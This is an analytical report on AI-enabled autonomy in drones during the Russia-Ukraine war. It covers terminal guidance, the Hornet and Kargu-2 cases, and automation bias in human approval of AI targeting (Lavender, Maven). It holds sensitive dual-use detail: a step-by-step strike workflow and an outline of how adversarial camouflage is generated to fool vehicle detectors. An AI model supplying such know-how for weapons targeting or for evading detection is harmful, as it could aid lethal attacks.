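Most Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers by radio while watching video from an onboard camera. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers. She reports that the radio link often fails just before impact because Russian troops put portable jammers around valuable equipment. Each jammer drowns out signals within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

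Terminal guidance lets the drone finish without the link. With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems, a strike goes as follows:

1. The pilot enters a PIN to unlock the targeting software, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use it.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows the strength of the signal. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot turns on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through it.
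3. The pilot searches the video for a target, with an enlarged picture in one corner to help identify it.
4. The pilot decides to attack and locks the software onto the target.
5. The software tracks the target and steers towards it. While the link lasts, the pilot can still nudge the drone towards thinner armour.
6. If the link fails, the drone carries on and hits the target alone.

At step 4, a person makes the lethal decision about a particular vehicle they can see. Software takes over only the tracking and the final stretch of flight.

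The TFL-1, a rival module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, works in much the same way. When the pilot flips a switch, one algorithm follows the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. According to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026), the pilot of a newer drone with this module can lock a target up to 1 kilometre away and correct the attack until the link fails. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone needs 36 seconds to cover that distance. If jamming cuts the link just after the lock, nobody can call off the attack in that time, even if the target's crew surrenders.

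A drone that searches an area for any tank or truck has no step 4, so US policy counts it as autonomous. The locked drone counts as semi-autonomous, though the two may carry nearly the same software. The Ukrainian company ZIR sells a module that detects targets by itself and can tell infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks apart. The company is working towards drones that fly to a zone, find targets and attack them without any communication.

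The Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine uses to attack Russian oil refineries, can fly itself along parts of a route with more than 1,000 waypoints, but an operator mostly steers the final approach by hand. The operator works from a 15- to 20-page plan for that target. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, and people steered all the machines remotely.

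### Where the hit rates come from

The best-known figure for terminal guidance comes from CSIS. Bondar's summary says the share of successful strikes rose from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, and calls this a three- to fourfold improvement. That is correct only if the earlier rate was about 20 percent, since a rise from 10 to 70 percent would be sevenfold.

Front-line operators reported that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Guidance would make success between 1.4 and 2.7 times as likely as it is with those pilots.

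The figure of 70 to 80 percent is based on agreement among interviewees from several military organisations and companies, not on a count of launches. Some of those companies sell the technology. A hit also may not destroy the target. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably reach the tank but may not strike a vulnerable spot.

Later figures are no more reliable. Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025) repeats results that Ukrainian soldiers gave to *Le Monde*. DroneXL (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation of the Bumblebee by C.J. Chivers, who spent 18 months reporting on these drones. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) quotes a Russian Telegram channel on the Hornet, a newer drone with a longer range.

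| Drone or module | Claim | Who made it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 | All of the first 10 launches hit | A unit trying the module out | Інше ТВ |
| TFL-1 | About half of 20 launches succeeded | A pilot in the 412th "Nemesis" brigade | Інше ТВ |
| TFL-1 | Missions are 2 to 4 times as effective | The manufacturers | 24 Канал |
| Bumblebee | More than 70 percent hit | Developers and the Ukrainian military | DroneXL |
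| Hornet | More than 80 percent succeed | A Russian Telegram channel | Modern Ghana |

The pilot's figure of about half is probably the most useful, because it comes from combat and he has no product to sell. It is also the lowest hit rate in the table. But it is based on only 20 launches, so a true rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent would fit his result. The manufacturers gave no details of the tests behind their figures. The Russian channel examines Ukrainian drones closely, but it can't know how many Hornets Ukraine launched.

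None of these is an independent count. A good test would record every launch, including drones that never arrived, and assign the modules to crews at random. Otherwise, the comparison could understate the benefit of guidance if crews save guided drones for the hardest targets, or overstate it if they save them for the large vehicles that software recognises best. In the *New York Times* report, a pilot twice sent ordinary quadcopters to hit a suspected Russian drone team in some warehouses, and jammers stopped both. A crew with a Bumblebee made the third attempt. If this case is typical, guided drones get the harder jobs, and their hit rates understate the benefit.

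The number of guided drones is also uncertain. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Bondar estimated, according to Breaking Defense, that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, but nobody seems to have published how many did. About 20 brigades were using the TFL-1 by November 2025. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 targets in June 2026 but does not separate guided drones from the rest, so the share of strikes that used guidance remains unknown.

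### Jamming, pilots, chips and vision

UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) reports that Ukrainian experts name jamming as one of the main reasons for building autonomous drones. In his interview with Schneider, Horowitz called the ability to finish a strike without a link "an absolute necessity" for militaries fighting amid heavy jamming. The arithmetic of the human check predicts that jamming would have this effect.

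But guidance would be useful even without an enemy jammer, because a hill can also break the link. The pilot's video and commands may lag by two to three seconds, and a truck doing 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time.

The shortage of skilled pilots also matters a great deal. Ordinary pilots succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time and experts 30 to 50 percent, even though they face the same jammers in the same war. Software can supply part of the missing skill, and soldiers learn to use it in half an hour to a day. But a pilot who hunts other drones may need up to six months to become effective, according to Гілл, in *Україна вибудовує нову оборону від дронів* (2026). Of more than 300 Ukrainian crews doing this in 2025, 170 shot down nothing, largely because they were new and lacked training and equipment. The shortage of skilled pilots is part of a wider shortage of soldiers.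 Russia has many more, and Ukrainian officers told CSIS that their central aim is to replace people in direct combat with machines.

Cheap processors made the software worth buying. A TFL-1 costs $50 to $100, no more than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. A module that adds 10 percent to the cost pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than a tenth, for example from 15 to 17 percent. An army would have good reason to buy it even if the claimed hit rate of 70 to 80 percent were badly exaggerated.

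Jamming created the demand for more independent drones, but meeting it required vision models that could recognise targets from farther away. Ukrainian software could once do so only from about 300 metres, roughly the edge of a portable jammer's reach. By early 2025 it managed 1 kilometre on average in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions, so a pilot could lock onto the target well before the jammer took effect.

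Bondar's findings also support the capability view. She writes that full autonomy is absent mainly because the technology isn't good enough yet, and that Ukraine's long-term goal is to increase autonomy as far as doing so improves results. Under that goal, however, people would remain in charge of engagement decisions.

### What fibre-optic drones reveal

Besides terminal guidance, drones can counter jamming with a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them as they fly. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so the pilot can steer until impact. It can stretch for kilometres, but Horowitz pointed out to Schneider that somebody might cut it. According to 24 Канал, fibre-optic control used to be the main way to counter jamming.

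The use of cable-guided drones comes close to the comparison that the capability view needs, in which software improves while the link keeps working. If better software were enough to make armies give up control, they would have had little reason to put up with a trailing cable. Their choice of cable on such a scale suggests that they were content to leave the pilot in charge where they could. However, this is evidence of what armies bought, and it is weaker evidence of how crews would have behaved with good guidance software on the same drones.

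Optical fibre for drones became hard to get in 2026. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads The Fourth Law, says in Censor.NET's *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified* that manufacturers and units are switching to autonomous guidance because it is cheaper, works at greater range and depends less on scarce parts. He sells autonomous guidance, so he has a commercial interest in recommending it. He does not give better target selection than a pilot's as a reason for switching. If he is right, the fibre shortage led units to shift some of the flying from pilots to software.

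There is a stronger case that capability changed how drones are steered. The VGI-9 takes over once the pilot locks the target, whether or not a jammer is present, and even a pilot with a working link can then make only small corrections. Pilots accept this at least partly because the software can follow a target moving at 80 kilometres an hour, which few people can do through a delayed video feed. So people still chose the target, but they handed the task of hitting it to software that did it better.

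### Drones that find their own targets

In March 2025, Bondar told Nover that "killer robots" were not deployed in Ukraine, at least not yet (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). The disputed strike near Bakhmut that a Ukrainian drone maker described would be an exception. A year later, the Hornet made her statement harder to defend.

The Hornet is a small fixed-wing drone made by a company belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who is also behind the Bumblebee. Ukraine uses it against Russian supply trucks far behind the front, especially on the roads to Crimea. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports that the weapons expert Nick Brown told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, then use AI to direct them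 onto Russian military targets "as they find them". Its makers trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. If nobody approves the individual targets, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon by the US definition.

Distance helps explain why Ukraine would want more autonomous drones. Small FPV drones reach about 30 kilometres beyond the front, and until recently the zone between 30 and 120 kilometres was relatively safe for Russian convoys. Keeping a live video link to hundreds of drones that far away is hard, and a moving truck will have left its last known coordinates by the time a drone arrives.

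People may still be involved in the Hornet drone's targeting decisions. Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym* (2026) reports that Russian engineers who took apart crashed Hornets found a radio control channel. It runs on frequencies that Russian army radios also use, so the Russians can't jam it without disrupting their own communications. The drone doesn't need a constant link and locks onto its target from about 500 metres. An operator could use the channel to approve or refuse a target, but its existence doesn't show that operators do so.

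Russian commentators are the most certain that the Hornet drone chooses its own targets. In Украина.ру's *Ведет свободную охоту* (2026), the military historian Yuri Knutov describes balloons that carry Hornets to a chosen square on the map, where the drones search without an operator for anything that resembles a stored image of a tank, truck or soldier. He also supposes that a Hornet with a nearly empty battery attacks whatever it sees, including buses, but gives no evidence. According to Фещук's *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (2026), the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said in July 2026 that the Americans had handed the choice of target entirely to program code. Both men were speaking to Russian state media, which have an interest in making a Ukrainian weapon look indiscriminate.

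In October Kuzyakin said that the Hornet uses preset algorithms for navigation and recognition instead of "smart AI", as Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) reports. This is compatible with his earlier statement, because a preset recognition program can pick out a truck without anyone's approval, just as the Harpy picks out a radar. If both statements are true, the Hornet is much more independent than a Bumblebee without needing to be more intelligent.

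Ukrainian experts disagree more about what counts as full autonomy than about what the drones do. UNN quotes the view that AI selects and recognises targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian drone units publicise. It also quotes an expert who thinks operators will remain necessary for years, because they can guide the drone to the right area before it "begins searching for and identifying" the target by itself. He takes this to mean that full autonomy is still distant, but a drone that then attacks without approval would already fit the US definition of an autonomous weapon. A recording that showed whether an operator approved the target after the drone found it would be better evidence of whether a strike met that definition than another expert's opinion.

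Russia and Ukraine have both worked on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). One Russian model, the Tyuvik, homes in on a target chosen by an operator. Another, the V2U, has a range of up to 100 kilometres and can navigate with some autonomy, and Russia is probably producing it in quantity.

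Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The existence of such designs doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. Analysts suspect that Russia has been sending jet-powered drones in daylight, when they are less effective, partly to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

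### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous report of autonomous weapons attacking people comes from an earlier war, in Libya. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. It said that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and soldiers. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without a data link to the operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

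The panel's wording doesn't establish that this was the first case of an autonomous weapon killing people, as many readers concluded. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted drone made any given attack. The phrase about programming describes what the weapon could do, and the Kargu-2 has both a manual and an autonomous mode, as WRVO (2021) noted. The panel didn't record which mode the crews used, what they set the munition to look for, or whether they had chosen targets before launch. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel never stated for certain that these weapons killed anyone.

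Part of the confusion comes from the panel's sentence "These suffered significant casualties". A press article that the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook reports that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the drones. But the panel's sentence directly follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems and goes on to describe how their crews tried to avoid jamming, so "These" seems to mean the missile launchers.

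The panel's job was to find breaches of an arms embargo, and it listed the delivery of the Kargu-2 as one. For that purpose, the weapon's arrival in Libya mattered more than who or what had picked its targets. The case shows that by 2020 an army probably had a weapon able to search and attack on its own, but it is weak evidence that anyone used it that way.

### What moved independence in this war

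Ukrainian and Russian crews have handed steering over to software for several reasons. Jamming and a shortage of good pilots made it harder to keep a person flying the drone to the end, while better machine vision and cheap chips made automated steering practical. These capabilities were necessary for the change, and for fast targets they were in themselves a reason to make it. Crews have handed over the choice of target much less. Pilots who had a good link, either through a cable or before jamming began, normally kept choosing the targets.

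The Hornet is the most important possible exception, but it appeared at a distance where people struggle to monitor each drone, which fits the separate-dimensions view. The capability view also helps explain the timing, because Ukraine could hardly send drones to look for military trucks on a road until software could recognise them, however much it wanted to hit them. So far, evidence from the war supports the view that circumstances decide when armies want independence and capability limits when they can have it.

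Other wars will only partly resemble the one in Ukraine. Ukraine is fighting for its existence against a larger army, under some of the heaviest jamming anywhere, and it has no legal definition of autonomous weapons that might slow its adoption of them. Most targets near the front are military. An air force that controls the sky and has secure satellite links would be under much less pressure to let drones choose targets. The pressure might be greater for two navies jamming each other across hundreds of kilometres of ocean. Jamming also matters little for software like Israel's, which recommends targets to officers at headquarters.

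The Hornet's hidden radio channel could eventually provide a better test than fibre of why drones are allowed to choose targets. If jam-resistant links become common at long range and Ukraine uses them to put a person back in charge of each target, that would be strong evidence that lost communications were the cause. If Ukraine still leaves the choice to the drones when operators have a good link and time to look, that would be the first example supporting the view that greater capability leads to more independence.

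## Whether human approval keeps its substance as machines improve

A Hornet drone counts as an autonomous weapon if Ukraine lets it attack trucks without anyone's approval. But when an officer approves every target a program proposes without examining any of them, the program doesn't count as autonomous, even though it has real authority over the choice of targets, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Software could therefore become more independent in lethal decisions while a human still approved every strike.

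### How a better machine can make a worse reviewer

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 proposed targets in an eight-hour day, and ten of them are wrong. (These numbers are invented.) She has nearly five minutes for each proposal and catches half the errors, so five wrong strikes go ahead. Engineers then improve the software until only one proposal in 200 is wrong. Because it works so well, headquarters asks for 1,000 proposals a day, which leaves her 29 seconds for each. After weeks of approving good targets in a hurry, she catches only a tenth of the five daily errors, so on average 4.5 wrong strikes a day go ahead.

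The strikes are now much more accurate, but the reviewer contributes almost nothing to their accuracy. If headquarters had kept to 100 proposals a day, she would still have five minutes for each, but only one proposal every two days would be wrong. She has less time to check each proposal because there are more of them, and she expects to find fewer errors because the software is more accurate. An army can limit the number of proposals, but it is unlikely to want less accurate software.

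*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. Even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and they might click "approve" just as inattentively.

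Even an attentive person can't verify a computer's decisions as it makes them if it weighs more factors than she can, and faster. She can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". For example, if a program picks out a man from patterns in thousands of phone records, a reviewer can't repeat the analysis in a minute. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

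Laboratory results partly support her. In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation in tasks such as flying and process control. They measured relationships on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. More automation was linked to better performance while the automation worked (0.51), but to worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34). The second relationship strengthened to −0.90 when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. But that figure appears to rest on only two experiments, and most of the 18 used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same experiments, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system.

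A complete breakdown is also easier to notice than one wrong target in 200. The closest evidence on accuracy itself comes from a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the review found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kahn and her co-authors conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison supports the slightly narrower claim that people become less careful when they rarely see a machine fail. Even if people are more likely to accept a machine's errors, they won't necessarily accept more errors in total, because an accurate machine makes fewer of them.

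### What the military experiments measured

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each participant had ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to view a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, the participant gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change the answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomly chose whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

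People with moderate familiarity with AI relied on it most. They changed their answers after AI advice 29 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the least familiar people and 22 percent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a tool but not enough to recognise its limits. Reliance also varied with skill at the task. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

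Changing an answer isn't necessarily automation bias, because about half the recommendations were right. Describing the AI as extensively tested increased the share of answers people changed by only about 1.7 percentage points. The experiment varied what people heard about the AI's testing, not how often the AI was right, so it only indirectly tests whether accuracy makes reviewers careless.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it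 an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

The cadets also got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The adjustment should remove some of that advantage, but the study can't show that military training caused the rest of the difference, because the cadets knew more about AI and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier.

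The most striking result seems to point the other way, but its figures are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. They call this algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or roughly 524 rounds in total. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet had already given the answer that the AI recommended. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

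Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. Both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong, so the description alone made cadets defer more. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and in a real army it would usually be sensible to trust a better-tested system more. As a machine's record improves, though, scrutiny could weaken in the same way.

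The best evidence that soldiers distrust targeting software comes from two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). The experiments tested how a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets affected decisions. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

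These participants were much more like the people who do this job than a sample of the public would be, and they were most cautious where mistakes would be worst. That counts against the idea that people simply accept whatever a machine proposes. But in the study they had no queue of targets or commander demanding more strikes, and one reader of the blog wondered whether being observed changed their behavior. Explanations could also do harm if they make a wrong target more convincing.

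Surveys of American officers likewise find conditional trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imaginary system at once to estimate how each affects people's trust. Officers trusted AI more if it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. Lushenko thinks this contradicts claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The evidence is limited, since his Modern War Institute article on trust in battlefield AI, *Trust but Verify*, draws on nearly 100 responses from a convenience sample.

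Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve AI weapons that they don't trust. If so, researchers would have to study officers' decisions on particular targets, rather than ask how they feel about AI, to find out whether they would stop a bad strike.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries under human supervision shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in an automated aid started a series of human and machine failures, which the established practice of favouring automated settings made worse.

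Supervision clearly failed. The machine misidentified aircraft, and its operators' organisation had already made relying on it normal practice. People can therefore trust a machine more than its accuracy warrants, even when no long record of success has made them complacent. Short decision times probably made the mistake harder to correct, since a crew that doubts a warning of an incoming missile may have only seconds to decide.

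The Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake when they disbelieved Aegis. More trust in the machine would probably have saved the airliner, while less might have saved the three aircrew. Telling crews to be more sceptical can't prevent both mistakes, so they need a way to judge when the machine is likely to be wrong.

### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military was using a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. According to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. People formally approved or rejected each target, but reports suggested that many operators trusted the system enough to approve its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that pace, one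 officer could get through 37,000 names in just over five 40-hour weeks.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they suggest that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before accepting a target.

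That explanation would clear the operators of automation bias, but it wouldn't show that people decided on individual targets. If commanders set a confidence threshold and their staff approved nearly everyone above it, the main human decision was the threshold. The program would then have sorted people into targets and non-targets under a general order, much as the brigade commander's munitions picked out tanks inside her box.

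Tal Mimran, an expert on military technology and law who has taken part in targeting deliberations, gives a more reassuring account of Gospel, another Israeli system that recommends targets. He told SIGNAL Media that after a system locates a target, a team of experts weighs the intelligence, the risks, the military benefit and the legality of an attack. He stresses that commanders may disregard Gospel's recommendations. A team that does all this is making a real decision. But the power to disregard a recommendation is only formal authority, and Mimran's account of Gospel can't establish how officers used another system. The military's records could help if they show how long each review took, what other evidence reviewers opened and how many proposals they refused.

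The number of proposals matters as well as how each one is reviewed. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) separates the effect of decision support systems on people's responses to recommendations from their effect on how many lawful targets an army can find and attack, and how quickly. An army could review every target conscientiously and still destroy far more targets than it could have found without the software. The reports on Lavender don't show that reviews became shorter because the program had become more accurate. Demand for more targets could have shortened them even with a mediocre program.

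### Maven and the commander's dashboard

The Maven Smart System is the main American example of AI decision support. It combines data from many sources and uses computer vision, software that interprets images, to help staff identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

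Whether replacing 2,000 people with 20 reduces scrutiny depends on what the other 1,980 did. If they mostly copied coordinates between systems, the software may have left the remaining staff more time for judgment. But if many of them compared sources and argued about what an image showed, replacing them removed an informal check.

Horowitz told Schneider that he worries more about senior leaders trusting such tools too much than about drone swarms, because the procedures, training and incentives that apply to crews in the field don't necessarily apply to those leaders. He expects dashboards like Maven to go from showing where enemy forces are to making increasingly specific recommendations about what to do. The pooled experiments found that people were least able to cope with a failure at this same step, from analysing information to choosing actions.

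Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) describes a four-day exercise in which software developed under Maven gave targeting teams recommendations in real time. The US Air Force wanted to speed up decisions and "reduce cognitive load". This could free people to think about the hardest cases, or let them approve more cases with less thought.

Horowitz's concern is plausible, partly because senior leaders often get slow feedback. A pilot sees a drone hit a decoy, while a general who has chosen the wrong campaign may not find out for months. Data about war is also scarce, and missing sensors or enemy deception can skew it, according to CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026). But Horowitz has little evidence for singling out senior leaders. His experiments used the public and cadets, and Lushenko's war college officers, who are closer to senior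 command, were fairly selective about which systems they would trust.

The aircraft experiments measured whether people accepted wrong advice, but none measured whether people failed to act because a machine gave no warning. What a dashboard leaves out may be its greatest danger. A commander may question a marker that labels a building as a headquarters, but she is much less likely to ask about a school next door that isn't on the screen.

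### Making approval more than a formality

In the aircraft experiments, people had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. With targeting software, the reviewer usually starts from the machine's proposal, so the experiments may understate how much people would defer in a headquarters. A possible remedy is to follow the experiments' order, with an officer looking at the unmarked image and recording a judgment before the software displays its own. Kahn and colleagues report that the best designs against automation bias encourage people to question a machine's output and verify it independently.

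Keeping a person active in the final step may also help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots who kept control of weapon release while a computer found and identified the target responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation. This is modest evidence, because faster responses don't necessarily mean better judgment about targets, but it suggests that the human step can keep people alert if it requires them to do something.

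Training can also help. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most operator training because ordinary work gives operators so little practice. She suggested letting them control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. A targeting team could similarly work through some cases without the AI. She also thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a pace that they can follow, even when that is less efficient.

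To measure whether reviewers still catch mistakes, commanders could add deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, with safeguards to prevent an actual strike. The refusal rate is a much weaker measure, since a reviewer who refuses only one proposal in 500 may be careless or may have an excellent machine. Bainbridge warned that if a computer is made to fail artificially often, its operators will stop trusting it. Commanders would therefore have to tell reviewers that the queue contains tests and show them the software's real error rate separately.

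*Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian Army project, put participants in realistic simulations and monitored their decisions to shoot or hold fire. Researchers could use the same method to test the central claim that greater accuracy alone weakens the human check. They could give some participants an AI that is wrong one time in ten and others an AI that is wrong one time in 200, keep the workload the same for weeks, and compare the share of errors that each group catches. The claim would hold if the second group caught a much smaller share.

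All these remedies take time, which the software was meant to save. In the invented example, giving each of the 1,000 daily proposals nearly five minutes would take ten reviewers. An army can review that many proposals this carefully if it pays for enough reviewers.

Human approval can therefore keep its substance as machines improve, but requiring approval doesn't guarantee this. The Israeli experiments show that trained people don't automatically accept what software proposes, at least when they have time and know that the harm could be great. Approval is most likely to become a formality where reviewers have seconds for each case and no evidence apart from the machine's. More capable machines contribute to both conditions because they produce more targets than people can examine and rely on analysis that people can't repeat. Accuracy by itself could plausibly make reviewers careless too,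 but the evidence for this so far comes mainly from civilian experiments.

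## Whether more capable systems are reliable enough to act alone

If reviewers approve targets without examining them, the number of wrong strikes depends almost entirely on the machine. Engineers usually report a machine's average accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. A commander who is thinking of dropping the human check also needs to know how well the machine will work over places the engineers never filmed, against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and whether all her drones might have the same flaw.

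### A tank in the snow

Engineers train and test a hypothetical classifier on drone video, 95 percent of it filmed in summer and 5 percent in snow. It misclassifies 0.4 percent of the summer scenes and 10 percent of the snowy ones, for an average error rate of 0.88 percent. That is just under 0.95 percent, the threshold below which the fictional commander with working links gained by letting her machines act alone. In January, when nine scenes in ten have snow, the same software is wrong 9 percent of the time, a rate at which strikes without a human check do more harm than good.

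Researchers call it distribution shift when the scenes in which a classifier is used differ from those on which it was trained and tested. A classifier trained to identify tanks learns whatever separated them from everything else in its training video. That may be the turret and the gun, but it may also be a dark hull against pale grass. In Ukraine, Russian crews have also changed the shape of their tanks by welding cages and sheet-metal sheds over them to stop drones. A soldier who sees the gun sticking out can work out that the vehicle is a tank, but a classifier trained only on ordinary tanks may not recognise it.

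Bloomberg News reported in early 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and its accuracy could fall below 30 percent in snow. The software has probably improved since then. The figures also seem to measure how often Maven recognised tanks, not how often it mistook other objects, such as buses, for tanks.

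Supporters of the capability view can point out that engineers will film more snow, and that models trained on more varied scenes usually cope better with new ones. But engineers can only film conditions they have thought of and can reach, and before a war they have little footage of what the enemy's vehicles will look like after six months of fighting.

### Camouflage designed for software

An enemy can also deliberately create unfamiliar conditions with adversarial camouflage, a pattern calculated to make a detector fail. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes the first method for putting such a pattern on a vehicle. The designer trains a neural network to predict the score the detector will give a simulated vehicle with a given pattern, then alternates between searching for the pattern with the lowest predicted score and improving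 the network's predictions. Later methods produced mosaic-like patterns without using the detector's internal weights, so an enemy may not need to steal the code and might only need a captured drone to test patterns on.

In *FCA* (2021), a detector recognised a simulated car with high confidence, but once the researchers had covered the car in their camouflage pattern, the detector labelled it as something else or missed it entirely. Such camouflage works less well in real conditions. In *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier patterns were less effective because their designers had neglected changes in the weather. Their method accounts for weather and lighting, and it beat the earlier ones against six detectors, both in simulation and in the real world.

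Drones mostly look down, and *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) tests camouflage against vehicle detection from that angle. Patterns designed without practical restrictions worked very well, but those that would be easier to apply worked less well. Changing only the vehicle's shape was less effective than changing its surface, but changing both was nearly as effective as the unrestricted patterns.

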